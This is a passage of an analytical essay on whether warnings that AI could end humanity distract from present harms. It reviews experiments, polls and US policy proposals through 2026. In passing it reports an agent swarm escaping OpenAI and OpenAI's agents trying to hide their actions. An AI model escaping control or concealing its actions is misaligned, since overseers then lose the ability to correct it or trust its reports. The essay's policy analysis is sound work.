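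The evidence on how companies steer discussion is thin. When Google's Gemini produced historically inaccurate pictures in 2024, Google's chief executive called them "unacceptable" and took the feature offline, so he was willing to talk about a present harm that embarrassed the company. OpenAI whistleblowers alleged that the company had used restrictive agreements to stop employees warning regulators about safety risks, which would make little sense if it saw such warnings as useful publicity. But these are only two examples, and the chief executives who signed the 2023 statement on extinction are an obvious example of company leaders drawing attention to that risk.

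California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems and vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order covered bias, fraud and job losses as well as future dangers. So politicians did not ignore present harms, but the warnings may still have diverted some of their attention. California's legislators debated and passed the bill on catastrophic risk before Newsom vetoed it, and they could have spent that time on something else.

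Swoboda and colleagues also doubt that attention to one danger has to reduce attention to another, since a person who starts worrying about extinction may become more interested in AI's other effects. They accept some trade-offs. For instance, removing bias from a model's training data may do nothing to stop a superintelligence. But they still find the distraction argument "largely unsupported".

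That seems right about the argument as they reconstruct it, though they mostly show that its supporters haven't proved cause and effect. In 2023, Richards and colleagues, who also doubt that AI will cause extinction, made a simpler version of the argument that doesn't depend on any of the four effects. They argued that people and institutions have limited attention and tend to focus on what others are focusing on.

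### What headlines do to readers

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of extinction crowds out concern about AI's present harms in three online experiments with 10,800 people. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to human existence. Other groups read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the writing style would be the same for every topic.

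Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, or how serious their impact would be. The immediate harms included bias, misinformation and job losses. The table shows how much the headlines about existential risk changed the average rating. An asterisk marks a result that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they ran.

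| What participants rated | February 2024, 3,000 people (US) | May 2024, 3,000 people (half US, half UK) | June 2024, 4,800 people (US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

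The headlines made people somewhat more afraid of catastrophe, but in most cases did not make them less worried about immediate harms. The exception was in May, when people who had read about existential risk rated the expected impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Distraction would produce such a drop, and the result only just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (adjusted P = 0.051).

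The drop did not recur in June, in a larger experiment where each person rated every statement instead of just one of each type. Judging by the published figures, the true effect in June was probably between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4. But that experiment had no British participants, so it can't show whether the headlines affect British readers differently.

Hoes was cautious in a University of Zurich press release, saying that people who discuss long-term risks do not automatically become less alert to today's problems. Some defenders of the warnings have gone further. The essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites the experiments as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". It also points out that Hoes had called worries about extinction "sci-fi doom", so she was unlikely to have wanted a result that helped people with those worries.

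The experiments are good evidence against a simple version of the distraction argument, in which frightening people about extinction makes them stop worrying about jobs or bias. But participants read five headlines once, whereas critics object to years of coverage. Ratings also don't make people choose between harms, since a person can give every harm a nine. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants to rank the risks or sign a petition, but their article concentrates on the ratings.

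None of the outcomes listed for these experiments covered people's views on who owns AI companies or profits from them. After reading the extinction headlines, a person could be as worried about losing her job as before and still not wonder who would benefit if she lost it. The weak version of the critics' complaint is about this failure to ask who benefits, which the experiments did not test.

### Which warnings move people to act

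*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) made people choose between worries about AI, to find out which messages would make them sign a petition or contact a representative. In October 2025, the researchers showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, and each question displayed four of the messages. People picked the most and least compelling of the four.

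Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Weapons of mass destruction came in the middle, and inequality, mental health and existential risk did poorly, with existential risk scoring lowest overall. Trippenbach and colleagues write in their abstract that existential risk came last "across all demographics", but in their detailed results it was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

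Three messages are a small sample for a whole theme. One odd message, about an AI therapist that made its user "doubt what's even real anymore", sharply lowered the mental health score, and a badly written message about extinction could have lowered that theme's score in the same way. Trippenbach and colleagues, who take extinction seriously, also recommend that campaigners win support by talking about jobs and children, then push for safety tests and audits that would also help against catastrophe. If that worked, talk of present harms would draw attention to extinction, the reverse of what critics fear.

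If warnings of extinction are so bad at getting people to act, they probably weren't drawing many supporters away from campaigns about jobs. But the result isn't much comfort to the critics, because messages about inequality, the theme closest to their own, also did badly. (People aged 25 to 34 were an exception, and responded to inequality more than to anything else.)

The researchers' focus groups suggest another reason why people overlook the conflict over AI. Participants cared a great deal about jobs, but they seldom connected the risk to their own job with politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain. This also depoliticizes AI, without anyone mentioning humanity. Not everyone thought this way. A participant from Illinois complained that "the rich people, or the tech bros" saw only "dollar signs" in AI.

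### Polls after the September warnings

Those interviews took place before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warnings of extinction filled the news. A few days after he resigned, the polling firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults for Politico. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would destroy humanity, including 17% who thought it almost certain. About half thought AI leaders who gave these warnings believed them, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing, much as critics of criti-hype do.

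A poll at the end of the month is more useful because the same people answered questions about both extinction and AI companies. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. These figures add up to 147%, so at least 47% of respondents held both views. Fear of extinction doesn't prevent people from distrusting the companies, although the poll can't show whether people would distrust them even more without the warnings about extinction.

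Quinnipiac also asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or AI agents doing so by themselves. Even after weeks of news about rogue agents, 52% chose humans and 33% chose AI agents. Respondents may have been thinking of terrorists or foreign governments rather than shareholders, but most evidently had not come to see AI itself as the only source of danger.

Americans also kept worrying about everyday harms, with 53% expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported in September that most Americans worried about AI models harming people on their own, and that Americans were also concerned about jobs. In October, a Chapman University survey found people more afraid of what AI might do to politics or the economy than of climate change or running short of money, according to Marketplace's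 *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026).

Many Americans already saw a conflict over who gains and loses from AI before the warnings. *Poll shows 71% of Americans think AI is progressing too quickly* (Çelebi, 2026) reported that in May 2026 they expected low-paid workers to be at risk of losing jobs while high earners and technology companies benefited. People's own incomes seem to affect their views. Quinnipiac University Poll (2025) found that Americans with lower incomes tended to see AI as a threat, while those with higher incomes tended to see it as a benefit. A survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland), which Trippenbach and colleagues drew on, also found more concern about AI's negative effects among people with lower incomes. Both findings about income are from 2025, so they can't show whether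 the September warnings affected rich and poor differently.

Britain had an earlier burst of publicity about extinction when it hosted the AI Safety Summit in November 2023. That week, according to YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic*, only 18% of Britons said that AI made them think first of humanity's survival, while half said everyday matters such as jobs. These figures had barely changed since YouGov last asked, so the coverage had apparently not affected what people thought of first.

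Comparing polls with different questions is risky. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five American surveys and found that wording mattered, partly because many people choose a middle answer when there is one. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* found that 41% were concerned about the end of the human race, against 84% about misinformation. But the question was about "a technology" ending the human race, which need not be AI, so the gap between that 41% and Quinnipiac's 73% is poor evidence of how much the September warnings changed people's minds.

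### Time, space and money

Critics mostly mean that talk of extinction takes up institutions' time, which surveys don't measure. A person can worry about both extinction and unemployment, but a parliamentary committee has to choose a subject for its next hearing. At the British summit, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and the other covered democracy, human rights and fairness. Swoboda and colleagues reply that international meetings naturally concentrate on global dangers, much as climate summits spend more time on warming than on habitat loss. That may justify the agenda, but it still used time that could have gone to other subjects.

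Swoboda and colleagues mention that organisations working on AI ethics have continued to receive funding. In August 2023, for example, less than three months after the statement on extinction, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years. Its previous grant had been $570,000 over five years. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in funding, but nobody knows what the foundation would have given without the warnings.

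A study could settle this by tracking newspaper space, legislative time and research grants before and after a sudden burst of warnings. Coxon's resignation would be a good case, because nothing suggests he timed it around news about wages or biased software. Researchers could measure how much attention newspapers and legislators gave to present harms before and after it, and record whether each article or hearing mentioned who owns or profits from AI. Grants take longer to change, so the 2023 statement would be a better starting point for studying them.

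The researchers would need to look at the number of articles about jobs as well as their share of AI coverage. Suppose newspapers go from 100 articles a week about AI, 40 of them on jobs, to 200 articles, 60 of them on jobs. The share about jobs falls from 40% to 30%, but readers get 50% more articles on jobs. They would also need a comparison, such as newspapers that gave Coxon little space because they were covering a hurricane or a local election. If coverage of jobs fell most in the papers that wrote most about extinction, the critics would have good evidence of crowding out.

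Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) come fairly close to testing this for newspapers in *Method, Mind, and Morality*. They used computers to sort millions of newspaper articles and social media posts about AI from 2018 to 2024 by topic, and conducted 57 interviews with AI professionals. One difficulty they identify is how people decide who is responsible for AI's effects on society, which is much of what the critics want to know. But they were building a theory of how people make sense of AI, and did not test whether stories about extinction displaced other stories. Hoes and Gilardi didn't measure news coverage, hearings or grants, and it isn't clear that anyone has yet done the full study.

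## Whether speaking for humanity strengthens the companies or the public

Critics worry about newspaper space and committee hearings largely because they expect warnings in humanity's name to lead to rules that suit the largest AI companies and leave the important decisions to experts. Defenders predict that the same warnings will lead to limits on those companies. Since 2023, Americans have made several prominent attempts to act on the warnings, and six of them provide some evidence for each side.

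### Licences and a veto

On 16 May 2023, two weeks before the Center for AI Safety released its statement on extinction, Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most capable AI models. He wanted a new agency to issue the licences and be able to revoke them. IBM's witness at the same hearing preferred regulating particular uses of AI. Microsoft backed licensing later that month.

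This proposal best fits the critics' prediction, for the reason given in the essay in The Nation, which is that rich firms could meet such rules more easily than their smaller competitors. Altman said the rules shouldn't burden small companies and open-source projects, but a startup trying to catch up with OpenAI would eventually have needed a licence too.

Two senators included licensing in an outline for a law that September, but Congress never passed one, so it created neither an agency to serve the public nor a barrier against OpenAI's competitors. By May 2025, Altman was telling senators that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing a model would be disastrous.

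California came closer to passing a law. In 2024 State Senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, which the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm co-sponsored. It would have applied to models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10²⁶ calculations. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut the models down, and the state could have sued them over a catastrophe. The bill also provided for a public computing cluster, so that researchers and startups would depend less on the big companies' machines.

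OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then said its benefits probably outweighed its costs. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported it, and so did Elon Musk, even though he owned an AI company. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

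Most of the largest companies fought this bill, though critics would have expected them to welcome it. The simplest explanation is that they thought it would cost them money. Newsom vetoed the bill, as they had asked, but didn't say that their lobbying had persuaded him. He then invited a group of academics to advise the state, so the experts gained influence. A year later he signed a milder bill by Wiener, SB 53, which makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

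### Amodei's plan and Anthropic's draft

The weekend after Jacob Coxon resigned, Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay calling for slower progress. He argued that AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He also feared that within six to twelve months, a swarm of agents like the one that escaped from OpenAI could take over the entire internet.

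He proposed three steps. First, each frontier AI company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) wrote that Altman and Musk both responded favourably. Karpf agreed with Amodei that a commercial race made the danger worse. But he pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself.

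A coordinated slowdown could make everyone safer, but it would also suit Anthropic, because the leading companies stay ahead if all of them slow down together. Amodei wrote that a coordinated plan would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". He also admitted that some of the coordination would be "legally challenging", presumably because competition law stops rivals from agreeing to hold back their products.

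The first result was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement with President Trump that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. It calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start".

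Three weeks of alarm about human extinction had therefore led the companies to promise to monitor themselves, which is close to what critics had predicted. However, Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that Trump had been resisting calls from Amodei, Altman and Musk for more government oversight, so at least in public, the executives were asking for more regulation than they got.

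On 16 October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which made it clearer what the company wanted in private. The draft was last edited on 29 September, the day of the accord. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the bill used a threshold of 10²⁵ calculations and a revenue test of $500 million, so it was aimed at large developers, including Anthropic itself.

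The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court for an order blocking a model, and no other agency could suspend one (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Outside evaluators would check the models, and the companies could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.

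Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, found Anthropic's draft AI bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. The draft would let evaluators certify themselves and would never allow the Commerce Department to set standards for them. It would require a court to consider how blocking a model might harm its developer, but not the harm from leaving the model available.

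Anthropic's draft would also override state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53. The FRONTIER Act would override many of the same laws. An early version of that bill would have done so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). But Anthropic's draft would go further and stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. OpenAI had published its own proposal in June. Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's proposal described the plan to override state laws in far more detail than the methods for measuring danger.

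The best evidence for the critics' prediction is that a company that warns of danger to humanity wrote a bill that would make it hard for the government to stop the company. Amodei had argued in June that the government should be able to block dangerous models, but the draft allows this only under very narrow conditions.

Hashim offered a more sympathetic explanation, that the draft came from a company trying to protect itself after a capricious administration had targeted it. A president who could block any model without going to court might use that power against companies he disliked. Hashim also found that the draft handled companies' security, containment failures and AI that does AI research better than the FRONTIER Act did.

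Most of the draft's leading opponents were people who take catastrophic risk seriously, and their fear for humanity gave them a reason to attack an AI company. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, which had co-sponsored SB 1047, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". Anthropic then said that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed laws with five elements, including embedded evaluators and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Amodei still rejected a pause, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable".

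### A ban and a lawsuit

On 3 September, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announced a bill to stop "AI oligarchs" from building machines that people couldn't control. The press release from Sanders's Senate office was titled *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Sanders and Casar published the details of the bill on 23 September.

The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would have to show the department their plans before developing an advanced system and get its approval before releasing one. Some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison.

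The proposed ban could affect products that already exist. Sanders and Casar's summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines a system as superintelligent if it can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. The bill would also ban systems with certain warning signs, such as the ability to deceive people, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). OpenAI's agents tried to hide what they had done in July, so a strict regulator might decide that the ban covered them.

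Cappelletti reported that employees at OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted something "more measured". The bill has little chance of passing in a Republican Congress.

The proposal would hardly suit the largest companies, which contradicts half of the critics' prediction. The other half is better supported, because officials would make most of the decisions, with advice from a scientific and technical board. Voters would have more influence over a federal department than over Anthropic, but they still wouldn't decide which models to allow.

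The sixth case is a lawsuit that the consumer group Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed in San Francisco on 12 November 2026 against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the nonprofits want to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

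The same kind of warning can also protect a company. In its leaked share prospectus, which Basu quoted, Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies list risks in a prospectus partly so that shareholders can't complain later that they weren't warned. Public Citizen and its allies are trying to use such admissions as grounds for a court to intervene.

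The case may fail, since a warning about a future model doesn't prove that a company is breaking the law now. If it succeeds, executives may decide it's safer to say less about the danger, and the public would lose a source of information. The case is less than a month old, so neither side can count it as a victory yet.

### How the predictions did

The critics' prediction has two parts, so the table scores them separately.

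| Case | Would it suit the largest firms? | Would it leave decisions to experts? | Would it limit those firms? | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing calls, 2023 | Probably | Mostly, through an agency | Yes, if the agency was strict | No law |
| SB 1047, 2024 | No, and most of them opposed it | Partly, through auditors | Yes | Vetoed |
| Amodei's plan, 2026 | Partly, by protecting the leader's position | Largely, through evaluators | Yes, if every company was bound | One company's promise, then a voluntary accord |
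| Anthropic's draft bill, 2026 | Largely | Partly, though judges would decide whether to block a model | Only in narrow cases | Under revision |
| Sanders and Casar bill, 2026 | No | Largely, through a department | Yes, severely | Unlikely to pass |
| Public Citizen's suit, 2026 | No | No, a court would decide | Yes, if it succeeds | Undecided |

The critics' view fits the proposals that came from companies, while the defenders' view fits the others. All six proposals drew on warnings of catastrophe, so you could have predicted a proposal's contents better from who wrote it than from whether it invoked humanity.

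The defenders' main difficulty is the last column, because only SB 53 has yet forced a frontier AI company to do anything. Its effect is modest, and it came out of the failure of a stronger bill, SB 1047. Companies benefit when proposals fail because they can carry on as before, but this doesn't show that talk of extinction helped them. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 over the objections of the people most worried about extinction, and the bill probably wouldn't have existed without them.

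Six cases are also too few to settle the matter, and all of them are American.

### Scholars on the influence of the warnings

Some scholars think the warnings affect policy more subtly, by changing which rules seem reasonable. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three short texts, each chosen to represent one group: MIRI's *The Problem* for people who fear extinction, a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen for those who want AI to advance as fast as possible, and a statement of research principles by DAIR, Timnit Gebru's institute, for critics of present harms.

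They conclude that each text treats the future as nearly fixed unless people adopt its remedy. MIRI's picture favours technical experts and global central control, Andreessen's favours entrepreneurs and markets, and DAIR's favours decisions by the communities that AI affects. Like O'Sullivan, they object to the computing threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order, which they think reduced regulation to technical containment.

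This supports what the critics say about experts but not what they say about companies. MIRI wants a worldwide ban on what OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to build, and a technocrat who enforced that ban could be very bad for their business. The study also relies on one text for each group. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that they don't know how such ideas reach policymakers, and they leave that for later research based on interviews.

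In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) make the stronger claim that the story of catastrophic AI is already creating "political lock-in effects". Lock-in normally means that an early choice makes it hard to change course later. Their examples include a speech in which Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning about extinction, and Yoshua Bengio's appointment to help lead work on a European code of practice for AI.

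These examples show influence, but not lock-in. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, another of their examples, and Biden's order lasted until his successor revoked it. They also write that Andreessen's ties to Vice President JD Vance helped bring existential risk to the centre of American policy, but Oldenburg and Papyshev cite Andreessen as someone who treats such fears as an enemy of progress. His firm lobbied against SB 1047.

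In the main part of their study, Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that few considered politics or the power of the big technology companies. This supports the critics' complaint, at least among academic authors, that people who discuss a threat to humanity overlook who owns AI. But they searched for the papers in September 2024, before the worst incidents and the sharpest arguments about the companies.

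In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), AlgorithmWatch, a European nonprofit that investigates automated systems, explains why companies might prefer to talk about extinction. Almost everyone agrees that extinction would be bad, so a policy aimed at preventing it can seem neutral even when it pushes aside questions of rights and justice. AlgorithmWatch calls this an "illusion of neutrality".

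They also argue that extinction doesn't threaten a company's profits, because the company keeps making money if AI stays under control, and profits no longer matter if everyone is dead. But a rule about discrimination or working conditions could cost the company money next year.

That argument is clever, but it leaves out the remedies. A ban on superintelligence would threaten profits immediately, as would a long pause or the auditors and lawsuits in SB 1047. The argument works better against safety research, which a company can pay for while it keeps building AI. Loi and colleagues say they take long-term risks seriously, and their proposals, such as assessing how an AI system affects people's rights, could be adopted alongside a ban.

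### The nation instead of humanity

If politicians stopped talking about humanity, as a critic might want, they might talk about national rivalry instead. In September 2026, Trump told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. He again described AI as a race and said that "we're leading now over China by a lot", Roll Call reported.

The "we" in that sentence includes both Nvidia's shareholders and the warehouse worker whose device times her breaks. Calling them Americans makes them no more likely to agree about profits or wages than calling them human beings. The national version is also more useful to the companies, because it gives people a reason to speed them up to beat China rather than slow them down to protect the species. Oldenburg and Papyshev observed something similar in an earlier Trump order, which presented regulation as an obstacle to American leadership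 and matched what companies were lobbying for.

Carl Schmitt complained that humanity has no enemy. Because a nation can have one, it is easier to treat a dissenter as disloyal to a nation than to humanity. A union that strikes at a data centre might annoy people who care about humanity, but a politician who speaks for the nation could accuse it of helping China.

Amodei warns of danger to everyone, but the paper on AI leadership in 2028 from his company, Anthropic, argues that "democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead". The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes his plan for democracies to share supply chains and deny their adversaries access. In his November essay, his first reason for rejecting a pause is that authoritarian states must not build AI first. He would slow development because of the danger to humanity, but the rivalry with China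 gives him a reason not to stop it, so Anthropic can keep building AI.

He may still be right about China, because if its government would build superintelligence anyway, an American pause could leave the danger in place and give a dictatorship the lead. The usual reply, which follows from MIRI's account, is that there is no point in winning the race if your own system then kills you. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the rivalry partly to the belief that whoever first builds roughly human-level AI will gain a lasting advantage, and that belief could be wrong.

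There are also options between stopping alone and racing. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that American limits would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on. Amodei says the White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline is a small measure, but the two governments would have had little reason to discuss one if their interests were entirely opposed.

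Appeals to the nation don't always help companies. Export controls stop American chipmakers from selling their best products in China, which costs them a lot of money. But the controls are meant to keep the United States ahead of China, and they do nothing to share the industry's profits with American workers.

Bernie Sanders already names the owners when he warns of a threat to humanity. The data centre bill that he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced in March does more about ownership than any of the six cases. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sanders's Senate office, says the bill is meant to ensure "the safety of humanity" and attacks "billionaire Big Tech oligarchs".

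That bill would stop new data centres from being built until Congress had passed laws to prevent job losses and share AI companies' wealth with the American people. *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters* adds that the bill would ban exports of AI chips to countries without similar protections, including China. Its sponsors therefore appeal to humanity, workers and the nation while still demanding a share of the owners' money.

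Sanders was attacking billionaires long before he talked about AI, so his choice of words may have had little effect on his policies. The same is true of Trump, who would probably have opposed regulation anyway. If American politicians stopped talking about humanity, there is no obvious reason to expect them to start talking about who owns AI. Trump already prefers to talk about beating China, and he has left the companies to police themselves.
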